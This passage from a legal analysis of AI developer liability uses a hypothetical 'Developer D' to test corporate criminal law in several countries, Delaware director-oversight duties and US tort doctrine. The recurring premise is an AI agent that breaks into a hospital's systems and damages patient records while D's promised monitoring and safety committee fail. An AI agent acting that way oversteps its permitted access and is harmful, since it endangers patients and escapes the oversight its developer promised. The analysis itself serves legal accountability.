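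The Code defines corporate culture as an "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part of it where the activity took place, so a written policy is only part of the evidence. If D's framework promises monitoring but its managers routinely ignore the backlog of alerts, both facts are relevant, and the second seems to be better evidence of what D permitted.

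Section 12.4, on offenses of negligence, comes even closer to D's situation. A company can be negligent even if no individual employee was, provided its conduct as a whole is negligent. The court may add up the conduct of any number of employees, which the judge in the P&O case had refused to do. Evidence of negligence includes inadequate management or supervision and a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons", a description that closely fits a safety committee that never meets.

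Prosecutors have made little use of these provisions. When the Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed corporate criminal responsibility in 2020, it found few cases on the culture test. One reason may be that proving what a large company's culture tolerated takes far more evidence than proving what one manager did. The provisions also only determine when an existing offense counts as the company's, so the prosecutor still needs an offense that fits the facts.

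### Failing to supervise and failing to prevent

German law has no corporate crime in the strict sense, but it does allow regulatory fines against companies. § 130 of the Act on Regulatory Offenses (OWiG) applies when a business owner intentionally or negligently omits the supervision needed to prevent violations of the business's duties, and a violation that carries a criminal penalty or a fine occurs. In a company, the duty to supervise falls on the directors and certain other managers, and § 30 allows the authorities to fine the company for their acts or omissions.

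The authorities do not have to identify the employee who committed the violation. On causation, they have to prove only that proper supervision would have prevented the violation or made it considerably more difficult. This is easier to prove than causation in an ordinary negligence claim, where the hospital must show that a fully staffed monitoring team would have stopped D's agent.

In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig used these provisions to fine Volkswagen €1 billion over its diesel engines, after finding failures of supervision in the department that developed them. The fine consisted of a €5 million penalty and €995 million to remove the company's economic benefit. Unlike the claimant in the Audi case, the prosecutors did not have to name the engineer responsible for the software.

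A company with a good compliance program may be able to show that it supervised properly. Even if it cannot, the program may reduce its fine. Germany's highest court held in 2017 that a court setting a fine must consider how far the company had installed an effective compliance system, and may consider improvements the company made after the proceedings began.

British failure-to-prevent offenses make corporate liability easier to establish but give the company a defense. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organization is guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, bribes someone to win business for it. The prosecution need not prove that anyone else in the organization knew. The organization can avoid conviction through a procedures defense, by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Because it bears the burden of proof, the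 defense fails if the jury cannot decide whether the procedures were adequate.

A jury rejected this defense in 2018 in the case of Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about thirty employees. Skansen argued that a firm of its size, working from one open-plan office, did not need elaborate policies, and that its general rules on honesty and its payment controls were enough. It had also reported the bribe to the police itself. It had stopped trading by the time of the trial, so the judge could impose no useful penalty, but the verdict shows that a jury may find a general promise of good conduct inadequate.

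Since September 1, 2025, large organizations have also been liable under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 for failing to prevent fraud. An organization is large if it meets two of three criteria: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. It is liable only if a person associated with it committed one of the frauds listed in the Act, intending to benefit the organization or its clients. The organization can defend itself by proving that its prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The government's guidance describes what such procedures might include, but whether an organization followed it does not by itself decide whether the defense succeeds.

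These British defenses require a jury to judge an organization's internal rules after something has gone wrong. Italian law has required judges to do the same for 25 years, across a much longer list of crimes. It also gives private organizations a recognized role in writing the rules.

### Italy's organizational models

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes a company liable for listed crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest or to its advantage. This liability is officially administrative, but a criminal court decides it. The company can avoid liability through an organizational model, a set of internal rules and controls for preventing such crimes. Adopting a model is voluntary, as publishing a safety framework originally was, but a company without a model has little defense.

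What the company must show depends on who committed the crime. If it was a senior person, Article 6 requires the company to prove that:

- its management had adopted and effectively implemented a suitable model before the crime;
- a supervisory body with independent powers was responsible for checking the model;
- the offender evaded the model by fraud;
- the supervisory body had not neglected its work.

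Under Article 7, the company is liable for a subordinate's crime only if a failure of direction or supervision made the crime possible. There is no such failure if the company had adopted an effective compliance model before the crime. Under Article 8, the company can be liable even if nobody identifies the offender.

Trade associations may draft codes on which their members base their models. They send the codes to the Ministry of Justice, which has 30 days to comment. Italy's main industry federation, Confindustria (2025), describes this arrangement as "co-regulation" between the state and private business. The state decides which crimes companies must prevent, the companies work out how, and a judge may later examine the result.

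A developer's safety framework would fit this scheme in several respects. Like the Italian model, it identifies dangerous activities, sets controls for them and makes somebody responsible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, does some of the work of an Italian supervisory body, although that body is supposed to be independent of the people who make the decisions. Another difference is that the Italian model is meant to prevent crimes, whereas a safety framework mostly addresses what an AI model can do, so a framework that is excellent on biological weapons may contain nothing that would prevent false accounting.

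#### Models that existed only on paper

Italian judges examine both the text of a company's organizational model and how the company applied it. In December 2007, a fire at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin killed seven workers. The company was planning to close the plant and had put off spending on fire safety there. It had an organizational model, but the Turin court found that it had not implemented the model effectively, partly because a manager responsible for safety sat on the supervisory body and was therefore checking his own work. The court fined the company €1 million in 2011, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld its liability in 2014.

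The case also settled that a company can benefit from a crime even if it never wanted the resulting accident. The crime was to the company's advantage because the company had saved money on precautions. D saved money in the same way by keeping its monitoring team small.

D's idle committee has an even closer counterpart in a Milan judgment against the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena. In 2020 the court criticized the bank's supervisory body, which had wide powers to demand information but had done little more than take note of events. An appeal court acquitted the bank in 2023 because it found that the executives had committed no crime, so the criticism never became the basis of a final conviction. Because liability under Decree 231 depends on an underlying crime, the supervisory body's passivity no longer mattered after that finding.

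Companies have sometimes avoided liability because their compliance models were good. The chairman and chief executive of Impregilo, a construction company, had put misleading figures in statements to the market. The lower courts acquitted the company because it had a suitable model, which its leaders had circumvented. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in 2013. It thought the supervisory body had too little control over the statements, and it held that a model could be faulted even if it followed a trade association's code that the ministry had reviewed.

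When the case returned to the Supreme Court, a different panel confirmed the acquittal in a judgment published in 2022. It held that a crime does not in itself prove that the model was inadequate. Judges must assess whether the model was suitable from the company's position before the crime. If the model followed an association's code, a judge who still finds the company at fault must explain which rule or best practice the model failed to meet.

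The 2022 judgment offers a sensible answer to the problem of hindsight that Matusche-Beckmann raised about German civil law. A company can rely on a standard that existed before the accident, but the industry does not make the final decision on whether that standard was good enough. A company also cannot protect itself by writing a weak model and following it perfectly, because the judge must find the model itself suitable.

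In the title of the opening chapter of *Impresa e rischio penale* (2026), Bernasconi remarked that the decree, at 25, "is not in good health", and part of the chapter discusses possible reasons why it goes unapplied. Fewer organizational models have therefore been tested than one might expect after 25 years.

#### The reform bill of August 2026

The Italian government is trying to revise the decree. In February 2024 the justice ministry set up a working group, which delivered its proposal on December 22, 2025, according to *Il progetto di riforma del D.lgs. 231/2001 del Ministero della Giustizia* (2026), a paper from Assonime, the association of Italian joint-stock companies. The cabinet approved a bill on August 4, 2026, according to *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), from the builders' association ANCE. Parliament still had to consider the bill.

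The bill would make organizational fault the express basis of liability and drop the distinction between crimes by senior people and crimes by subordinates. A company would be liable only if it lacked a suitable organizational model, or implemented one ineffectively, and that failure caused or facilitated the crime. The draft text, *Revisione della disciplina della responsabilità amministrativa delle persone giuridiche*, would require prosecutors to specify the organizational deficiencies in the charge, so they could no longer allege only the crime and leave the company to explain itself.

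Models that follow a trade association's guidelines would be presumed to meet the statutory requirements. This goes further than the 2022 judgment, and it would give industry groups considerable influence over what counts as a good organization. The draft limits that influence somewhat, because a judge must take account of the guidelines only if they are adequate to prevent the crime, and the presumption covers what the model contains, not whether anyone carried it out. An association of AI developers might write guidelines that make D's framework look impressive, but those guidelines would not show that D had put the framework into practice, as minutes of actual meetings might.

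Two less prominent changes could matter more to AI developers. The law firm LCA explains the first in *Le novità del progetto di riforma della responsabilità amministrativa da reato* (2026): a company would be liable even if an individual goes unpunished because the company's organizational deficiencies meant that person was not to blame. D's overworked analyst comes close to fitting this description. Under the second, a judge dealing with a company headquartered abroad would have to consider the foreign country's rules and decide whether they are equivalent to Italy's requirements. An American developer could then try to defend itself with a document it had written for US regulators.

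The bill would also let a company that already had a model before the crime ask the court for time to fix it. The company would have to propose changes, repair the consequences of the crime and hand over any profit from it. If it did all this, the court would end the case. For serious crimes, this could happen at most twice. The arrangement is similar to the injunction that California's attorney general wants against OpenAI, except that the company would volunteer for it to avoid punishment.

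#### An offense for missing AI safeguards

Italy has added an AI offense to the list of crimes covered by Decree 231. Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, which inserted Article 437-bis into the criminal code, took effect on September 30, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Italy's cabinet, the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), argued when it announced the draft in June that safety could not be left to "merely formal obligations" where AI affects interests as important as life.

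Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analyzed the offense from the draft sent to parliament. It covers anyone who, while designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system, omits suitable technical safety measures or the necessary human oversight. The omission must create a concrete danger, but no death or injury is required. The sentence is one to five years in prison if the danger is to an individual's life or safety, and two to eight years if it is to public safety or the security of the state.

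Gross negligence is enough for this offense, although it reduces the sentence. A company whose people commit it is fined 600 to 1,000 "quotas", the decree's unit for fines. At the usual quota values, that is about €155,000 to €1.55 million, a trivial sum for a large developer. Losing the right to contract with public bodies or to advertise would probably hurt more. The government chose not to let courts shut down the company's whole business.

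Rinaldini worries that courts could read the negligent version of the offense so broadly that they impose strict liability in the name of gross negligence, because AI standards change quickly and even careful operators have difficulty predicting what a complex system will do. She advises companies with high-risk systems to document their safeguards and controls, since they will need those records to prove that they implemented their models effectively. The same advice would apply to safety frameworks.

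### Why American law uses compliance programs differently

US federal law never had the controlling-mind problem. Since the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Central railroad in 1909, a company has been criminally liable for what even a junior employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1972, an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction after a purchasing agent at one of its hotels in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund promoting the city. The court upheld the conviction even though the threat violated company policy and the agent's instructions.

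A compliance program is therefore not a defense in itself. It matters mainly before and after the trial. Federal prosecutors consider it when they decide whether to charge a company. Under Justice Department guidance, they ask whether the program is well designed, has adequate resources and authority, and works in practice. Since September 2024, the guidance has also covered how a company manages the risks of its own use of AI. In 2012, prosecutors charged a Morgan Stanley executive with evading the bank's controls but declined to charge the bank, noting that it had trained him on the bribery statute at least seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times.

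An effective compliance program can also reduce the sentence. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, every convicted organization starts with a culpability score of five, which sets the fine range at 1 to 2 times the base fine. The program lowers the score by three points. If nothing else changes the score, the range falls to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base fine, a 60% reduction. The organization generally loses this benefit if it unreasonably delayed reporting the offense.

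In May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division also promised not to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Companies do have an incentive to organize well, whether or not compliance programs reduce crime, but that incentive depends largely on prosecutors' discretion. Courts rarely rule on whether a program was adequate, so US criminal law provides much less guidance than Italy's about what a good private safety document looks like.

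### Which tests could reach Developer D?

Most of these offenses do not fit D's facts. Nobody died, which rules out corporate manslaughter. No person at D committed a crime for which the company could be liable, because the computer offenses that cover breaking into a hospital's systems generally require intention or at least recklessness. The AI agent broke in, but software is not an employee or an associated person under these statutes. § 130 has the most convenient rule on causation, but it also requires a violation that carries a penalty.

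English law has one broad offense that requires neither a death nor another crime. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business without exposing non-employees to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. Once the prosecution has proved the risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance for prosecutors treats charges under the 1974 Act as an alternative to corporate manslaughter.

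A hospital that has lost its records may not know which patients are allergic to penicillin, so D's agent plausibly created such a risk. D would argue that Parliament had factories and building sites in mind, and that any danger arose inside someone else's computers. This would be a new use of the Act. If a court allowed it, D would have to explain why it could not reasonably have hired more analysts, and its own framework would make that harder to explain.

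Suppose next that a patient dies because the damaged records no longer show an allergy. A corporate manslaughter charge then becomes possible, since senior managers presumably decided the size of the monitoring team and were supposed to sit on the committee. The framework would help show that they knew of the danger. But the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that bad management caused the death, and D's facts do not settle whether it did.

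The failure-to-prevent-fraud offense would require a different change to the facts. If a sales executive knew that the committee never met and cited it anyway to win British customers, the executive might have committed fraud by false representation. D could be liable for failing to prevent that fraud, even if its board knew nothing. Its defense would depend on its procedures for preventing fraud, such as checks on what its staff tell customers, and not on how well it monitored its AI agents.

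Article 437-bis fits D's failure better than any other offense here because it punishes the omission of human oversight. But it applies only to "high-risk" systems as the EU's AI Act defines them, and Rinaldini stresses that this classification depends on each system's intended purpose and actual use. It covers safety components of certain regulated products and listed uses in fields such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. An agent that D runs internally for research is probably not high-risk, even if it proves capable of hacking a hospital. If D had built the same agent to control equipment in an intensive-care ward, an Italian prosecutor might be able to bring charges over the understaffed monitoring before any patient was harmed.

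## Directors' liability for failed oversight

If Developer D has to pay the hospital $40 million, its shareholders lose money and may want to recover it from the directors who let it happen. Whether they can depends on the law of the state where D is incorporated. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this is often Delaware, even for companies headquartered in California. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and we will assume D is too.

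Delaware directors owe their company a duty of oversight. They breach it if they make no attempt to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Either way, shareholders who sue must show more than gross negligence; they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

### From Caremark to Boeing

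Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a company whose employees had allegedly broken health-care laws. Judge Allen (1996) only had to decide whether to approve a settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, but he used the opinion to explain directors' duties. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, as quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

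The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees had not reported suspicious transactions. Shareholders sued the bank's directors and lost because the bank had a reporting system. But the court classed failed oversight as disloyalty to the company. Delaware companies routinely adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and The D&O Diary (2026) explains that these clauses do not cover disloyalty. Shareholders therefore have more to prove, but directors who lose may have to pay personally.

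The first of the two big safety cases involved Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled everything, shut down all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed a lower court's dismissal of the shareholders' suit. Blue Bell's managers had dealt with food safety, but the shareholders alleged that its board had:

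- no committee responsible for food safety;
- no process requiring managers to report on it;
- no schedule for considering it, and no minutes suggesting regular discussion;
- no word of the worrying reports that managers had received, although it did hear some of the good news.

Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's holding that a board's failure to make any effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business supports an inference of bad faith.

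After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders made allegations that Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, called "remarkably similar." No board committee's charter mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled mainly financial risk and never asked for a presentation on the safety of the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the directors held an explicitly optional call. They first heard from the vice presidents in charge of engineering and safety for commercial airplanes in April 2019, after the second crash. Regulators had certified the plane, but a company can meet regulators' requirements without any monitoring by its board.

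The shareholders also had unusually direct evidence of what the directors knew. David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive, told the public that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. Neither claim was true on the facts alleged. Zurn inferred from these statements that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have been doing. The case settled before trial.

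The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. The court reasoned that a board depends on officers for timely information. Each officer must oversee his or her own area of responsibility, so the duty would presumably apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and to D's head of monitoring if that job is senior enough.

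### The committee that met

Boeing's settlement required it to create an Aerospace Safety Committee. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts, and shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the full board had discussed safety at every meeting.

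The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports that they said should have alarmed the directors. Zurn thought a warning had to signal a violation of law or an approaching disaster similar to the one that happened, and that mentioning a risk was not enough. Managers had told the directors, for example, that workers were still certifying production steps incorrectly and that two years of effort had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Zurn did not consider even this a red flag, because management was still working on the problem.

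D's shareholders would be in a much better position than these. If the directors approved a framework that names a safety committee, they can hardly say it never occurred to them that someone should receive reports about the agents. The framework would then serve much the same purpose as Calhoun's statements. If the committee consists of directors, they also know it has never met, which is strong evidence of bad faith.

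If the committee is made up of managers, the shareholders' case is harder, because the directors may honestly have assumed that it was meeting. The shareholders would have to show that the board heard nothing about the agents from any other source and never asked. The directors would answer that the test is whether they tried, and that they did so by adopting the framework. But it did not help Boeing's directors to point to slides that called safety an "enduring value." The managers who were supposed to sit on the committee have a weaker excuse than the directors.

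The small monitoring team is weaker evidence, because how many analysts to hire is normally a business decision. If the committee had met every month, heard about the backlog of alerts and decided to hire more analysts the following year, that decision might have been negligent toward the hospital, but D's directors would very probably defeat the oversight claim.

### Is AI safety "mission critical"?

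In both *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, the court demanded closer oversight because the risk was critical to the company's mission. Several recent writers think AI can be mission-critical too. Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that it is when it becomes essential to a company's operations. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares a board to Blue Bell's if the company's business runs increasingly through AI agents and no system informs the board of their risks. These arguments cover companies that merely use AI. They seem stronger for a developer, whose only product may be AI.

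*Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more skeptical about suing directors. It finds that in both Australia and Ireland, their decisions on adopting AI are "pretty watertight" against claims that they neglected the company's best interests. A court could accept this view and still apply *Marchand* to D, because whether a board received any reports is a separate question.

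The distinction between legal risk and business risk is a more serious obstacle. *AI in the Boardroom*, by the law firm partners Bafus, Bell and Grasso, says the duty applies particularly when AI is a "mission-critical business risk." But Delaware courts are very reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks, however important. Zurn quoted a 2022 decision that said no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone. D's directors would say that monitoring its own agents was not a matter of regulation, as food safety and airworthiness were.

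It is hard to deny that AI safety matters to a developer, so the dispute is probably more about whether the law requires the missing precaution. A voluntary promise to monitor agents may not be enough by itself. If a statute requires D to follow its framework, ignoring the promise also violates the statute, and the case is much closer to Blue Bell.

### Who may sue, and who gets the money

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can bypass the board only by pleading specific facts that suggest at least half the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because they face liability themselves. This requirement also protects officers. In the McDonald's case, the court dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023 (Goodwin, 2023). The claim against the officer then failed too (Duane Morris), because the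 directors no longer faced liability and could decide whether McDonald's should sue him.

Very few oversight cases reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thought it was perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to be tried.

Any recovery normally goes to the company, so the first Boeing suit produced $237.5 million for Boeing and nothing for the families of the dead, who had to seek compensation in other proceedings. The hospital would likewise get nothing from a suit against D's directors, and would benefit indirectly only if D could not otherwise pay what it owed.

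Shareholders also have to find out what happened in the boardroom. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect company records before they sue, and Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents this way in the first case. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal records, including minutes of the board and its committees and the materials that directors received. A shareholder who wants other records, such as emails, must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. But if a company lacks the minutes it should have, a court may order it to produce an equivalent.

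D's shareholders could still learn that the board never discussed the company's agents, because the board minutes would not mention them. But if the safety committee consists of managers, its empty minute book is not on the list. Private emails in which a director might admit that the board should have been asking questions are not on the list either, and such emails helped establish bad faith in the first Boeing case. After the change, shareholders can therefore prove more easily that a structure was missing than that anyone knew it was missing.

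### What public benefit status and a stock listing add

The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance profit against other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A director of such a company would struggle to argue that safety is peripheral to its mission.

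Public benefit corporation status otherwise has a limited effect on directors' liability. Delaware law treats the balancing duty as satisfied if the directors' decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. However, this protection applies only to decisions, so it does not cover directors who never considered how to monitor their agents.

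The people the duty is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. If D were a public benefit corporation, the hospital would be among those affected by its conduct, but the statute gives such outsiders no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. An attorney general may have more leverage. OpenAI, also a public benefit corporation, reached an agreement with attorneys general in October 2025. However, a critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the terms to help its stock offering.

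Listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing, because they then need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported an offer price of $83, and Anthropic's shares were trading by November 20. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, while 2% of the company is worth roughly $28 billion, judging by the share counts in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An ordinary oversight claim requires neither a minimum holding nor a listed company; Blue Bell, for example, was privately held. But the shareholder must have owned stock when the wrong occurred, so November's buyers generally cannot sue over earlier failures.

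These suits may matter more to Anthropic's public shareholders because they have so little voting power. One share, which the seven founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing that Lichtenberg quotes.

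The same structure could make it harder for a plaintiff to bypass the board. According to Ortutay, the trust alone elects three of the seven directors, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so a court might well conclude that the directors they chose could decide impartially whether to sue a founder, unless those directors had neglected their own oversight. A plaintiff could reply that the trust is less independent than it looks, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

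Listing also exposes a developer to suits by investors over misleading statements. Investors bring these suits for their own losses and do not need the board's permission. Boeing's investors brought such a case over the 2024 accident, and it survived a motion to dismiss even though the oversight claim did not. D could be liable to buyers of its shares if it falsely stated in the registration statement for those shares that a safety committee reviewed its agents' behavior, and this was important to investors. It could be liable even if its directors had believed the statement.

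## A developer's own rules as the measure of its fault

Developer D could admit that it promised a safety committee and that the committee never met, yet still deny negligence. D would argue that the law requires only reasonable care, and that a company can break a promise to do more without breaking the law. The hospital would argue that D set its own standard of care by publishing its framework.

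US courts mostly reject both arguments. In most states the hospital could show the jury D's internal rules, and the jury would consider them as one piece of evidence in deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. But the rules would not set the standard of care, so breaking them would not in itself be fault.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court reasoned that juries should consider an employer's safety rules because they reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are feasible without getting in the way of the work. This seems especially true of AI developers, since D's engineers know far better than any judge what it takes to monitor an agent. Och (2026) points out in *Negligence & AI* that, because there is no single federal standard for reasonable care with AI, plaintiffs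 may turn to a company's own policies and public statements and present them as a duty the company imposed on itself.

### A broken leg in Illinois

The best-known case on an organization's own rules began on November 5, 1960, when Dorrence Darling, who was 18, broke his leg in a college football game and went to the emergency room at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital. Dr. John Alexander, who was on call, applied traction and put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and eventually went cold. Over the next three days Alexander notched the cast, cut it back about three inches and finally split it with a saw. The saw cut the leg on both sides, and a witness reported a terrible stench.

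Darling stayed there until November 19, when he moved to a hospital in St. Louis. The leg had swollen against the cast, which cut off its blood supply, and much of the tissue was dead. After several operations, the surgeons amputated the leg eight inches below the knee. Alexander settled for $40,000. A jury awarded $150,000 against the hospital, which owed $110,000 after the settlement was deducted.

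Darling's lawyers had shown the jury the state's licensing regulations, the accreditation standards for hospitals, and the hospital's own bylaws. They argued that these documents defined the hospital's duty, so it was liable for any injury caused by breaking them. The hospital replied that only a licensed individual can practice medicine, that it had no power to tell a doctor what to do, and that it owed patients only the care customary in its community.

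Writing for the Illinois Supreme Court in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, Schaefer (1965) treated the regulations, standards and bylaws much like evidence of custom. They "aided the jury in deciding what was feasible" and what the hospital knew or should have known, but neither they nor custom settled the standard of care. The hospital complained that the trial judge's instructions singled out certain bylaws and accreditation rules. Schaefer saw no undue emphasis and noted that the judge had not told the jurors that the rules were decisive.

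The verdict stood because either of two failures could support it. The hospital had too few trained nurses who could recognize and report gangrene, and it had not reviewed Alexander's work or required him to consult a specialist. Nobody disputed that there had been no consultation, so the only issue was whether that was negligent, and the jury could reasonably find that it was.

D's case could go much the same way. Its analysts, like the nurses, were supposed to notice trouble and report it, and its committee's failure to meet resembles the missing consultation. D could not deny that failure, so the parties would argue about whether a reasonable developer would have let it happen. The framework would help the hospital show that D knew such a committee was useful and thought it could run one.

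*Darling* does not establish how much a company's own rules prove without other evidence. The hospital had not asked the judge to withdraw any issue from the jury, so one valid ground was enough to support the verdict, and Schaefer did not determine how much the bylaws had contributed. D's opponent should probably find an expert who can explain why the promised precautions were reasonable. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Johnson v. St. Bernard Hospital* (1979), for example, the plaintiff's medical expert had reviewed some of the hospital's bylaws along with the patient's records.

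### Does admitting the rules punish ambition?

Some courts exclude internal rules from evidence. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's Supreme Court reasoned that a cautious company may demand more of its employees than the law does. If plaintiffs could use those demands against it, the most careful companies would face the strictest standard, and a company would be safest with no rules. Virginia's highest court took the same position in a 1915 streetcar case, holding that people cannot set their legal duty to others by adopting private rules. Virginia's rule survived in 1976, when Carrico considered whether a hospital's staff bylaws and accreditation rules were admissible against one of its physicians.

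New York allows internal rules as evidence, but not if they require more than reasonable care. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man finding his seat in a dark auditorium fell onto a woman, and the opera house's stricter rules for its ushers did not help her claim. This compromise would put D's hospital in an awkward position, because the hospital wants to use the framework to show what reasonable care is but may not do so until a judge is satisfied that the framework requires no more than that.

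The argument about ambition holds for some promises. If D had promised to investigate every alert within five minutes, it could fairly say that an hour would have been reasonable. Its promise to monitor "all" agents might also be ambitious, if a careful developer would monitor only a sample.

Safety frameworks also contain promises of another kind, such as the safeguards that Anthropic ties to its capability thresholds. If a developer says a safeguard is necessary before it runs a model, it will have trouble telling a jury that the safeguard was optional. The ambition of D's promise also hardly explains why its committee never met. D could have held two meetings a year and still fallen well short of what it promised.

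Excluding the rules would also be somewhat one-sided if developers could still rely on them in their own defense. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear field, which found that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability. A developer that cites its framework in its defense should expect to be asked whether it followed that framework.

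US evidence law already protects companies that improve their precautions after an accident. If D hires twenty more analysts the week after the attack, the hospital generally cannot use that to prove the original team was too small. D's framework does not get this protection because D published it before the attack.

### Taking on a protective task

The hospital could also argue that D's promises created a duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task can be liable for performing it carelessly. For harm to third parties, US courts usually follow § 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. A typical defendant is an insurer that inspects a factory's machines for the owner and misses a fault that later injures a worker.

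The claimant must show that the defendant undertook a service for another, should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect a third person or their property, and failed to take reasonable care. The claimant must also establish at least one of these conditions:

- the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of physical harm;
- the defendant had undertaken to perform a duty that the other party owed to the third person;
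- the harm occurred because the other party or the third person relied on the undertaking.

The hospital would face two difficulties before it reached the list. First, it is unclear whom D serves by monitoring its own agents, whereas the insurer in the example serves the factory owner. The hospital might name D's customers or the public at large. Second, the hospital must show physical harm, which can include damage to property, and D would argue again that corrupted data is neither.

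Courts disagree about whether a promise is an undertaking if the company never starts to perform it. D started monitoring, though with too few people, but did nothing about the committee. It may therefore have a better defense for ignoring the committee promise than for monitoring inadequately.

*Increased risk.* The natural comparison is with a world in which D had never offered to monitor anything. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man was injured at an intersection where a builder had agreed to install traffic signals but had not yet done so. California's Supreme Court held that the delay did not increase the risk, because the intersection was only as dangerous as before. By the same reasoning, D's small team left the hospital no worse off than if there had been no team. The hospital would need to show that D relaxed some other precaution because of the monitoring. For example,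 D may have given its agents internet access only because analysts were supposed to be watching them. That is quite plausible, because frameworks often let a developer do more once a safeguard is in place, but the proof would be in D's files.

*A duty taken over from someone else.* This condition adds nothing to ordinary negligence in a claim against D, because D's duty to control its agents was its own from the start. It would fit a claim against an outside firm that D had hired to watch the agents, or possibly against an executive who had taken personal charge of the work.

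Reliance is the weak point in any stranger's claim. The hospital had no dealings with D and had probably never read its framework. To show reliance, it would have to identify something it would have done differently had D not promised to monitor its agents, such as disconnecting its patient records from the internet. Hospitals do not usually plan their security around the published policies of companies they have never dealt with. A business customer that read D's framework and then gave D's agents access to its systems would find reliance much easier to show.

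Section 324A also counts reliance by the other party. Suppose D rents servers from a cloud company that would have blocked suspicious outgoing traffic but left the job to D because of D's published promise. The hospital could try to use that reliance if someone at the cloud company would testify to it. The hospital might also argue that governments held off regulating developers because of the promises developers made in Seoul. That may be true, but the hospital would have to prove which law a legislature would otherwise have passed and that the law would have stopped the agent.

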